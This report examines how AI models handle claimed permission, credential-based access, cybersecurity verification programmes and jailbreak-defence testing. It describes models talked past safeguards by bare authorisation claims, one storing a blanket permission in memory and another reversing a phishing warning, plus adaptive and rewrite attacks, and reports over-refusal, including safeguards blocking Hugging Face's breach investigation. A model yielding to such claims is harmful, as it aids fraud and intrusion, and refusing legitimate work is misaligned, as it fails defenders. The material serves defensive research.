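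An admission of bad intent is much better evidence than a claim of good intent, because honest users rarely have a reason to say they mean harm. Even vetted users of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes some safeguards for security professionals, may not make requests with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI forbids dual-use hacking work that is malicious, lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond what the system's owner has authorised. Under that rule, the same request can be allowed or forbidden depending on a permission that isn't visible to the model.

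### Claims of permission in hackers' logs

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published an analysis of AI prompt logs from people it considered malicious or suspicious. The logs came from computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the computers' owners had accidentally exposed them online.

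Talos found that users usually just said they had permission, and the model complied. It found no elaborate disguises. One of the most common claims was that they owned the equipment. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. One fraudster saved a blanket claim of authorisation in the assistant's long-term memory, so it applied to every later session.

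In one case that came close to phishing, a bulk-mail operator wanted to send messages that looked like account notices to huge lists of addresses, partly to learn which addresses were still in use. The model flagged that the recipients had never signed up for the service and labeled the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the addresses belonged to about 50 million former users, but had elsewhere described the lists as other companies' audiences. After that reply, the model completely reversed its assessment and invented an innocent explanation for file names it had treated as suspicious.

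The text contained evidence against the user's claim, but the model explained it away, so a better intent check might have stopped the project. The same is partly true of a request for software to flood computers with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. The model began to object only after it had delivered the basic tool, when signs appeared that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

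One of the harder cases involved a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who used an assistant for security testing over 64 sessions. Some evidence pointed to genuine consultancy, including a test environment and a report attributed to a security company. But the assistant also ran a password-guessing attack that tried about 1.9 million passwords without success. It refused to run one attack on a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it accepted a short claim to own the site.

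Models sometimes requested proof. When asked to test one company's systems, a model requested a link to a bug bounty scheme or a written statement of what the company had authorised. This is sensible, but a chat assistant has trouble checking what the user provides. A link can show that a scheme exists, but not that the user is following its rules, and a user can forge a document. In some conversations, users got the model to continue just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

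Some claims were probably true. One user gave the model detailed rules from a real private bug bounty, listing which systems were open to testing and which were off limits. The model cooperated and helped produce more than 40 documented findings. Talos judged that the user was probably a legitimate researcher, who would have lost a useful assistant if the model had ignored every unverified claim.

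The logs show that a plain claim of legitimate purpose can get a model to comply, but not how often, because Talos gives neither the number of conversations nor an overall refusal rate. The sample consists of people careless enough to expose their records and may underrepresent those who gave up after an early refusal. The researchers acknowledge that they often couldn't tell whether users who described their work as security testing had a real client. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models are in a difficult position because they also have to support professionals who look for security flaws.

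### Matching content to credentials

Wybitul proposes to stop relying on the user's account of the purpose. The system would refuse requests in the grey zone by default and open particular kinds of content to users with the right credentials. It would work in four steps:

1. Experts divide a sensitive field into content categories and rate the risk of each.
2. The company chooses a form of verification for each category.
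3. While the model writes an answer, a classifier determines whether the text belongs to a restricted category.
4. If it does, the system checks the user's credentials and chooses a response.

For the biology of pathogens, the categories might look like this:

| Risk | Example | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for editing genes | Proof of identity |
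| High | Viral surface proteins | A biosafety certificate |

Existing risk lists usually name whole organisms or chemicals, which is too coarse for this purpose. Wybitul suggests breaking work with a dangerous pathogen into smaller parts, such as obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and using specialised equipment. Experts would then assess how often each part serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since its schedules list both controlled chemicals and their ingredients. This approach may work less well for some harmful projects, because every part may also be essential to ordinary research.

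An identity check costs less than $2 per user and is needed only once. It proves very little about the user's purpose, but it leaves a record for investigators and may deter some people. For high-risk categories, companies could rely on certificates that governments already issue to laboratories and their staff.

The response can also depend on how confident the classifier is. If an answer clearly belongs to a restricted category, the system refuses and names the credential the user would need. An honest user would then know why the request failed and what to do about it, which an ordinary refusal seldom explains. In a borderline case, the system might let the model write the answer but record more detail and review the text before release. Repeated violations could lead to tighter restrictions.

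The scheme would also make it harder to get help with a harmful project by splitting it into innocent-looking questions, because the attacker would need a credential for each question that falls into a restricted category. But the classifier still has to recognise the category, so an attacker who can disguise the subject wouldn't need a credential.

Wybitul considers three ways to build that step. First, a company could train a separate model for each level of access. This would be very secure because the lower-level models would lack the restricted knowledge, but the company might have to maintain dozens of models. Second, it could use classifiers outside the model, as Anthropic does. This method is proven, but attackers can sometimes exploit it when the classifier is weaker than the model. Third, the company could concentrate each kind of restricted knowledge in its own small module inside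 the model. The system would check the user's credentials whenever a module switched on, and an attacker who kept the module off would lose the knowledge stored there. This last design combines two recent training methods, and nobody has tested it.

### Who pays for the checks

If a company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse a request, honest users gain an option without anyone losing access. Wybitul is right to call this an improvement, provided the credentials are hard enough for attackers to obtain.

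The other use is to restrict answers that the company now gives freely, which can hurt honest users even if the system works perfectly. In the password-reset example, suppose that helping a scammer does only 15 units of damage and helping an honest user does one unit of good. Without credentials, the operator should release the email to everyone, because the 750 units of damage are less than the 950 units of benefit. Once credentials exist, the group without them contains 380 honest users and 49 scammers. Helping that group would do 735 units of damage for 380 of benefit, so the operator should now block the email for them, and the 380 honest users would lose an answer they used to get.

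Wybitul estimates that a very crude system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would add friction to about 0.85% of queries. The figure comes from a dataset of one million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the shares of topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "bacteria" or "immune". A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

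The estimate is rough. The search terms also included "neuro" and "protei", which would match many topics unrelated to pathogens, and the search would miss pathogen questions filed under other topic names. The data also left out business customers and companies that use the model through their own software, and professional biology is probably more common among them.

Even if 0.85% is about right, it is a share of traffic rather than of users. A virology laboratory could need verification for most of its questions, while nearly everybody else would never notice the system. That may still be reasonable, because the laboratory would have to verify its staff only once and is more likely than most users to have suitable certificates. An independent student with the same questions would find verification much harder.

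Phishing doesn't fit the scheme as well, because it has no single topic and few professional certificates cover writing emails. A company could ask the security officer to prove control of the employer's email domain, which most scammers couldn't do. This would confirm that the officer works there, but like other credentials it wouldn't verify the purpose of a particular request, and the officer could still send the finished email to customers instead of staff.

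### The programmes that exist

Anthropic and OpenAI run verification programmes for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same tools. OpenAI's began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a product called Daybreak. The table summarises Anthropic's rules as of October 2026 and OpenAI's more recent ones.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
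| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business verification, and a description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them | The same, plus proof of a security programme or a record of testing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a review involving the US government |
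| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking repairs | Identity or business verification |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests and research | Separate approval for advanced work |

An individual applying to Anthropic must have a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, statement of work or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

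According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations submit an application form, an outside company checks their business identity, and OpenAI then reviews their eligibility and suitability. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which protects the account even if somebody steals the password.

Approval reduces refusals without removing all the safeguards. In OpenAI's example from GPT-5.5, a user asks for working code that demonstrates a known security flaw. An ordinary user gets a warning, or a refusal with an offer of defensive help such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. A verified user gets the code. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's most capable general models keep their standard safeguards, and users need Red to get fewer refusals from them. Red also gives access to the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires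 a further approval.

Anthropic bans some activities at every tier, including extortion, election interference and attacks that knock systems offline. Its programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with biology. Neither company's ordinary approval covers work that customers do for outsiders. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate permission for each service it offers.

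Both companies try to limit who within an approved organisation can use the relaxed safeguards. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until an administrator turns them on, and users of its coding tool Codex who sign in through ChatGPT must also switch them on before making a request. Anthropic advises customers to give the highest tier only to staff whose work the lower tiers still block. A company can therefore give its security team permissions that its customer-service chatbot doesn't have.

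The programmes don't verify the purpose of each request. In-house and government teams applying for Red Team Access must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, but the model still relies on the user's claim that a particular test has approval. Verifying users makes such claims more credible because the company knows who made them and can withdraw access if they prove false. It also makes account-level monitoring more useful, since a banned user can't simply open another verified account under an invented name.

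The companies' descriptions contain no figures for applications, approvals or later removals, so it is hard to judge how well the programmes separate attackers from defenders. The programmes also do little for the security officer who wants a fake password-reset email. Red Team Access seems the closest match, since it covers authorised imitation of attackers, but a small employer with no testing team would struggle to qualify.

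### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Verification ties a person's name to sensitive questions. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and monitoring tools that hide individual identities. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default this includes human review of automated safety flags. Organisations that already have a data retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can avoid this for internal work. OpenAI's approval doesn't change an organisation's data settings, and customers who want OpenAI to retain nothing must request that separately.

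This is a serious drawback for security teams, whose prompts may contain stolen passwords or details of unfixed security flaws. A company could reasonably prefer refusals to leaving such material with a provider. But it is hard to see how a provider that kept no records could detect a vetted user who had turned to crime.

Access is also unequal. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, however skilled they are, and OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region. In an earlier October version of its rules, Anthropic explained that it considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody might compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These reasons are understandable, but an honest defender can be refused because of where it operates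 or who its customers are. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who can't get the usual certificates in their country, which would help some of them but involve a longer wait.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand is making Red Team decisions take longer. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. These delays are tolerable for planned work but much too long for a company already under attack.

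Verification mistakes can be difficult to correct. OpenAI removed some individual users' access because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again under its current rules, with no guarantee of approval. In the forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one person reports losing access through this error after having it for more than a month, then failing the new check. Nobody has confirmed that account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rule that support staff can't override a verification decision.

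Criminals can also steal an approved account. Axios reports that some of the hackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using compromised business accounts and access tokens. A verified account is a more attractive target than an ordinary one because it comes with weaker safeguards, so both companies require better account security from verified users. Anthropic requires participants to replace long-lived access keys at least every seven days. It will stop accepting such keys on 15 December 2026, even for its lowest tier. These precautions should make theft harder, but they don't protect against a dishonest employee with legitimate access.

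People can use open-weight models without showing credentials. The hacker in the Talos logs who switched to an uncensored model had spent a long time trying to persuade a restricted one to look for weaknesses in messaging apps. The uncensored model did the work quickly. Verification protects only the abilities that freely available models lack. As open models improve, it prevents less harm but inconveniences honest users just as much. The case for verification is therefore stronger for a company's most capable models than for routine help that an open model can provide.

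### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system carried out the whole intrusion, and the company used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

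The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. With it, they reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

Later accounts simplify this story. A Cisco Talos newsletter describes a refusal by one "primary cloud LLM" and adds that the refusal delayed the response. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July refers to several models from more than one provider and doesn't mention a delay, although switching models must have taken some time. The disclosure also doesn't specify whether the models themselves refused or outside classifiers blocked the requests.

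The case is good evidence that text-based safeguards can block a legitimate investigation. The newsletter uses it to argue that safeguards slow down defenders while criminals use unrestricted models. The case is poor evidence about what criminals use, though, because the intruder wasn't a criminal with an open model. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026), and Talos notes elsewhere that they were in an authorised evaluation with their safeguards deliberately relaxed.

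Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own computers before an attack. Verification could also help, since the lowest tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI now cover incident response and malware analysis, but defenders would need approval in advance. Even a two-day wait would have been a problem for Hugging Face, because the intruder moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend.

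### When the rule itself is unjust

So far, a legitimate purpose has meant one that the law or a system's owner permits. But people sometimes have good reasons to break a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models distinguish such cases from ordinary rule-breaking.

A language model wrote 1,290 requests for help in evading rules. Some of the rules were just, as a control. In the other cases, the authority had no right to impose the rule, the rule itself was unjust or absurd, it was applied unfairly, or the user had a strong reason for an exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords, employers and housing associations. In one case, a journalist needed help under authoritarian censorship. Another model removed cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule, so the injustice was meant to be obvious from the user's account.

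The researchers collected answers from 18 model versions available in spring 2026. The models gave usable advice on evading a rule in only 24.6% of cases when the rule didn't deserve obedience, compared with 4.2% when the rule was just.

That 75.4% includes both outright refusals and answers that offered sympathy, general information or a legal alternative without helping the user do what they had asked. Some of these answers may have been useful. For example, a tenant who wants to evade an unfair rule might do better with advice on how to challenge it.

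Many of the requests also needed dangerous knowledge, for example about cybersecurity or fraud. In the cases without such content, the models still refused or deflected 59.6% of the time. Pattison and colleagues conclude that dual-use content doesn't explain the pattern, but it seems to explain part of it, since their figures imply that models helped with about 40% of the safer requests and only about 13% of the dual-use ones. Still, 59.6% is high for requests where helping posed no separate danger, given that the researchers had selected cases of obvious injustice.

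Models that were more willing to help users evade rules weren't necessarily better at judging which rules deserved obedience. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of requests to evade rules that didn't deserve obedience, but also with 33.5% of requests to evade just ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the first kind. Gemini and Claude were best at telling the two kinds apart, but no model helped often with the first and rarely with the second.

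The models often discussed why the rule might not deserve to be followed and then declined to help anyway. The judge model detected such a discussion in 57.5% of these cases, but this figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the judge reported engagement too readily. The pattern still resembles results from intent checks in which a model correctly describes a user's goal and then gives the wrong verdict.

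Verification would not solve this problem. Even a photo ID that proves a user is a journalist can't show that a censorship law is unjust. Verification could also put that journalist in danger, since a government that punishes reporters might demand the company's records. The only safe assistant for people in that position may be one that judges the harm in the answer without asking who they are.

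## Testing against people who keep trying

A scammer who gets a refusal can reword the request and send it again. Many published attack success rates don't account for this, because researchers measured them by running a fixed list of requests once, and the list was often written before the defence existed. Attackers who can try again usually succeed much more often, but how much more depends on how researchers set up the test.

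### A test procedure

Whoever runs the test should settle six things before seeing any results:

1. Fix the policy. For phishing, it has to say whether a finished email for a staff exercise counts as harmful. Otherwise two judges can score the same answer differently and both be right.
2. Choose a set of harmful requests and a set of benign-sensitive ones. The harmful requests must be hard enough to show a difference. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried two popular test sets, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but their undefended models gave harmful answers to only 0.7% and 2.2% of the requests, which left a defence almost nothing to improve.
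3. Set the attacker's knowledge of the defence, the number of attempts at each goal, and what the attacker sees after a failure.
4. Have a separate model judge the released answers. If the defence's own checker did the scoring, every harmful answer it failed to recognise would count in its favour.
5. Audit that judge by having people label a sample of the same answers.
6. Report the uncertainty, with a confidence interval for each rate and at least one repeat of the attack.

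The test should cover the complete system, since software faults like the one in Anthropic's first large test can let harmful text through.

This testing doesn't have to take much compute for a small model. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per harmful goal on one consumer graphics card, and about 165 hours for all eight of their ten-attempt runs.

### Measuring false refusals

A defence that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so every test needs legitimate requests too. XSTest uses 250 safe requests to measure the false refusal rate. It also includes 200 unsafe requests with similar wording, because a model that answers everything would score well on the safe requests alone.

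XSTest has 250 safe requests, so each refusal adds 0.4 percentage points to the false refusal rate. A defence that refuses 49 of them has a rate of 19.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 25%. XSTest can therefore detect a large rise in false refusals but not a rise of one or two points.

OR-Bench, an "over-refusal" benchmark, serves the same purpose with other legitimate requests that look risky. In Thota and colleagues' tests, a single model giving a direct verdict wrongly blocked 15.1% of requests from OR-Bench and 11.9% from XSTest. All four versions of their verifier did worse on OR-Bench than on XSTest, so a developer can report a lower false positive rate just by choosing the easier benchmark.

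Their four XSTest rates (11.9%, 10.3%, 7.1% and 5.4%) are also slightly odd. None is a multiple of 0.4%, so none can come from a single pass over the 250 safe requests. They may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't explain how they were calculated.

Neither benchmark can replace testing with requests from an operator's own users. A company that serves security teams should add real requests for staff exercises, and a sample of ordinary traffic to estimate how often the defence interrupts other users.

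### Auditing the judge

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of an audit. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested the safeguards of deployed models on weapons and hacking questions. An attack counted as a success only if GPT-5.4-mini scored the answer high enough on compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained.

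Team members then labelled 600 answers themselves, with two people labelling a fifth of them (kappa 0.80). The automated judge agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. Those rates imply that the sample contained about 245 real successes, of which the judge missed about 58, and that it counted about 8 failed attacks as successes. The 89.0% may be slightly too high, because the team re-examined only the answers on which the judge and the people disagreed, which could raise agreement but not lower it.

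An operator can use such an audit to correct the reported attack success rate:

reported rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (reported rate − 0.023) / 0.741

| Rate according to the judge | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10.4% |
| 45% | 57.6% |

At low success rates, most of the error comes from false successes, and at high rates, most comes from missed ones. The two nearly cancel at around 10%. The correction is accurate only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on the new test, and here the judge missed 33% of real successes in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. Uncorrected results would therefore make biology safeguards look better than they are relative to cybersecurity safeguards.

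Repeated attempts make false successes more damaging. If a judge wrongly counts 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who fails ten times has a 21% chance of being credited with at least one success. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, since hardly any judge would mistake a plain refusal for harmful help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a related difficulty with its own jailbreak test, where both the grader and the model have to withstand attackers with large budgets.

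### Ten attempts instead of one

Bayoumi and colleagues tested the same defences against a fixed list of requests and against an attacker that could try again, using the two models and 300 harmful behaviours from their test of the risk gate. In the fixed test, each model received one prepared request per behaviour. In the adaptive test, another small language model acted as the attacker. It had up to ten attempts at each behaviour, received the reply and the judge's verdict after each failure, and stopped at the first success.

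They compared three defences. The self-reminder follows the user's message with a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting marks the message as data. The layered defence is the final design without the risk gate. It uses both of these methods and adds an answer review, in which the model rereads its own answer in a fresh context.

| Model and defence | Attack success, fixed test | Attack success, ten attempts | False refusals on XSTest |
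|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

Every defence did significantly worse when the attacker had ten attempts. On Qwen, the 95% confidence interval for the layered defence rose from 6.8–13.5% to 39.5–50.7%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) similarly showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks get past many published defences.

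Bayoumi and colleagues conclude, loosely, that the fixed test reports about three times as much protection on Qwen as the defences provide. Attack success rose by a factor of between 2.6 and 4.6 with a defence in place, but it also more than doubled without one. The gap between the undefended model and the layered defence grew from 24 points to 29.

On Qwen, the layered defence prevented 72% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the fixed test, but only 39% with ten attempts. On Llama, it prevented 82% and 76%, so the fixed test gave a fairly accurate idea of its relative benefit there.

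### The ranking that changed

On Llama, the fixed test showed no clear difference between the self-reminder and spotlighting. Attacks succeeded on 8.0% of behaviours with the self-reminder and 7.0% with spotlighting, a difference of three behaviours out of 300 (p = 0.64). When attackers had ten attempts, the rates were 16.3% and 31.3%, so attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against spotlighting.

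The fixed test could not distinguish the two defences, and a reader who ignored the uncertainty might have picked the weaker one. The paper overstates this result when it says the test ranked them in the wrong order. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker with several attempts can persuade the model to stop treating a message as data, whereas a plain statement of the model's safety duties gives the attacker less to argue against.

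That explanation may be right for Llama, but on Qwen, spotlighting did slightly better than the self-reminder even with ten attempts (56.7% against 60.3%, p = 0.36). An operator should therefore run the adaptive test on the model it plans to deploy.

### Persistence or learning

An attacker with ten attempts might succeed by learning from each refusal or just by having more chances. To separate the two, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 behaviours with Qwen but hid the replies, so that the attacker knew only that each attempt had failed.

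| Behaviours obtained, of 100 | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| One prepared request | 33 | 11 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

The attacker that could not see the replies achieved 30 of the 37 extra successes against the layered defence. Seeing the replies added the other seven, not a significant difference (p = 0.31). When the researchers reran the attack with the replies visible, they got the same totals, although about a quarter of the behaviours changed outcome.

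With only 100 behaviours, the test could easily have missed a real benefit of seven points. The attacker was also a small model, and a person or a stronger model might learn more from a refusal. Still, most of the rise came from trying again, so making refusals less informative would probably help less than limiting repeated attempts or linking them across an account.

If the ten attempts were independent and each succeeded with the probability from the fixed test, *p*, the attacker would obtain a behaviour at least once with probability

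1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

For the layered defence, this predicts 64% (1 − 0.903¹⁰) on Qwen and 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰) on Llama, but the observed rates were 45.0% and 11.7%. The fixed-test rate is roughly right for the attacker's first attempt, whose success rate was within seven percentage points of it in every configuration.

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that behaviours differ in difficulty. Some give way quickly, while others resist nearly every attempt, so a failure makes the next failure more likely. Suppose that half of the behaviours on Qwen could never be obtained and the other half gave way on 19.4% of attempts. The average for a single attempt would be 9.7%, and ten attempts would obtain

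0.5 × (1 − 0.806¹⁰) ≈ 44%

of the behaviours, very close to the observed 45.0%. On Llama, a similar split would need about 12% of behaviours to give way on a third of attempts and the rest never to do so.

An attacker who learned a lot from each failure could have beaten the independent prediction. This attacker fell well short of it. As in the hidden-reply test, anything the attacker learned mattered less than how hard each behaviour was.

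The rates of 9.7% after one attempt and 44% after ten are consistent with half of the behaviours being safe, but also with a smoother spread of difficulty (a beta distribution with parameters 0.485 and 4.515). After 100 attempts, the first model predicts 50% and the second 79%. Ten attempts aren't enough to distinguish them, so Bayoumi and colleagues are right to call their rates lower bounds.

Attackers with flexible goals also benefit when some harmful requests are easier to get past the checks than others. A scammer can switch from a request that the system keeps refusing to one that it lets through, because the scam doesn't depend on one particular email.

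### What the answer review adds, and what it costs

The researchers saved every answer that the review blocked during the fixed test. This let them calculate what the attack success rate would have been with only the two input defences.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Spotlighting alone | 20.3% | 7.0% |
| Spotlighting and self-reminder | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| The same, with answer review | 9.7% | 4.0% |

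Bayoumi and colleagues credit the review with almost all of the layered defence's advantage. That is true on Qwen when compared with spotlighting alone, where the review accounts for 8.6 of the 10.6 points. Compared with no defence, the review contributed about a third of the improvement on Qwen and about a ninth on Llama. The better conclusion is that, once an operator has one input defence, reviewing the answer adds more than a second input defence.

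The researchers did this calculation only for the fixed test, so the review's share under ten attempts is unknown. They argue that the review should hold up better because the model rereads the answer without seeing the attacker's message. They also point out that the two input defences tend to fail together, since 73% of the behaviours that got past spotlighting on Qwen also got past the self-reminder. But the self-reminder failed on 60% of all behaviours, so chance alone would produce a 60% overlap, and the shared weakness, though real, is smaller than the 73% suggests.

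A model that reviews its own answers can catch only the harm it recognises. That may explain why the layered defence failed on 45.0% of behaviours with Qwen but only 11.7% with Llama. Even with Llama, the defence's 4.7-point lead over the self-reminder could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The layered defence sharply raised false refusals but barely changed refusals of XSTest's unsafe requests, which went from 88.5% to 90.0% on Qwen and from 96.5% to 98.0% on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence still separates safe requests from unsafe ones. But the undefended models already refused nearly all the unsafe requests, so XSTest had little room to show an improvement that could be weighed against the added refusals of legitimate requests.

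The input defences caused most of the false refusals. The review caused only 16 of the 49 on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. An operator might benefit from keeping the review and dropping one of the input defences, but the researchers did not test that combination.

They also report that each additional defence reduces attack success by less, relative to the false refusals it adds. On Qwen, attack success fell by 11.7 points for each extra point of false refusals with the self-reminder, 6.3 with spotlighting and 2.9 with the layered defence. The 11.7 figure is based on only three additional refusals. The order is different on Llama, where the same calculation gives 2.1, 2.9 and 2.0 points.

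A weakness of the main comparison is that a single classifier judged every answer, and the paper reports no human audit of it. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that comparisons are safe because the same classifier scored every condition. That holds for comparisons between defences, but the classifier had up to ten chances to record a false success on each behaviour in the adaptive test and only one in the fixed test. The effect can't have been large on Llama with the layered defence. If the errors were independent, false successes on just 1.3% of attempts would have produced a success rate above the 11.7% observed.

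### One rewrite by an attacker who knows the design

Thota and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the verifier's general design but had only one attempt. GPT-5-Mini rewrote harmful benchmark requests so they appeared to have a legitimate purpose, without feedback from the defence. This produced 8,413 requests across the 18 datasets.

A rewrite can lose the original harmful aim, which would make the defence look better than it is, so another model checked every rewrite. Two people audited 1,000 of the rewrites (kappa 0.84), and the model agreed with their final labels 91.7% of the time.

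The attack success rate rose from 4.1% to 7.3% for the full verifier, and from 12.8% to 21.9% for a single model reasoning step by step. Thota and colleagues conclude that the full verifier degrades more gracefully. Its rate rose by fewer percentage points, but the proportional increases were similar, at 78% for the full verifier and 71% for the single model.

| Version | Attack success on rewritten requests |
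|---|---|
| Task Analyst only | 28.6% |
| Single model, direct verdict | 24.6% |
| Both must object | 24.1% |
| Single model reasoning step by step | 21.9% |
| Safety Analyst only | 16.4% |
| Majority vote | 15.3% |
| One round | 11.2% |
| Either objects | 9.6% |
| Full verifier | 7.3% |

The Task Analyst did worst, as expected from attacks designed to make the purpose look innocent. The Safety Analyst could still detect a usable phishing email, whatever reason the user gave for requesting it.

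The full verifier also missed less than the rule that blocks whenever either analyst objects (7.3% against 9.6%). In the earlier component test, the rule did better, missing 5.9% of harmful exchanges compared with the full verifier's 8.2%. For the full verifier to miss less, it must sometimes block an exchange that both analysts would have approved on their own. This could happen if an analyst changes its verdict in the second round, but the paper doesn't examine whether it did.

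Another figure in the table, the 24.1% attack success rate that Thota and colleagues report when both analysts must object, can't be right if all the versions used the same verdicts. That version releases everything the Task Analyst approves, so its rate can't be lower than the Task Analyst's own 28.6%. As in the component test, the analysts may have run again for each version, but the gap of at least 4.5 points is larger than the full verifier's lead over the either-objects rule. That lead is therefore weak evidence, although the full verifier wrongly blocked far fewer legitimate requests in the component test.

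In a second attack, the rewritten requests also included justifications aimed at the Judge, such as claims that the work was authorised. The attack success rate rose to 8.9% against the full verifier and 24.1% against the single model. The verifier did best on phishing (5.7%) and worst on malicious code (11.2%).

### Why 7.3% and 45.0% are not comparable

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't show that the verifier is six times as secure as the layered defence on Qwen.

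| | Bayoumi and colleagues | Thota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Up to ten per behaviour | One rewrite per request |
| Feedback after a failure | The reply and the verdict | None |
| Attacker's knowledge | Only what the replies reveal | The roles of the analysts and the Judge |
| Harmful requests | 300 behaviours from one benchmark | 8,413 rewrites from 18 datasets |
| Model doing the checking | The small open model that wrote the answer | Gemini-3-Flash |
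| What the rate counts | Behaviours obtained at least once | Rewritten requests whose harmful answers got through |

The number of attempts could explain the whole difference. If each rewrite had an independent 7.3% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 53% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower because some requests are harder than others, but nobody has tested this.

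The results on AdvBench show how much the measurements differ. Even before the rewriting, Thota and colleagues' full verifier had an attack success rate of 4.6%, while Bayoumi and colleagues measured 0.7% with no defence. Bayoumi and colleagues' models refused nearly everything in AdvBench, whereas Thota and colleagues seem to have scored the verifier mainly on exchanges that already contained a harmful answer.

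### Red-teaming Anthropic's cascades

Red-teaming means paying or asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its production cascade, whose first stage is a probe. Participants received sample questions with the scoring criteria and could earn up to $35,000. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts.

Cunningham and colleagues report one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No participant found an attack that worked on all eight forbidden questions.

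This is a far harder test than ten attempts by a small language model, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts. The previous cascade, which used a small language model in place of the probe, had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. If the new system were no better, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. The result shows that the production system did well while costing much less to run, but not that it is more secure than its predecessor.

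The number of attempts also overstates how many different attacks the testers tried. They averaged 114 attempts per hour, or one every 32 seconds, so many were probably automated or slight variations of earlier ones. The count of serious vulnerabilities leaves out any attack that got answers to five or fewer questions. That cutoff suits Anthropic's concern with attackers who need help at many stages of building a weapon, but a scammer may need only one answer.

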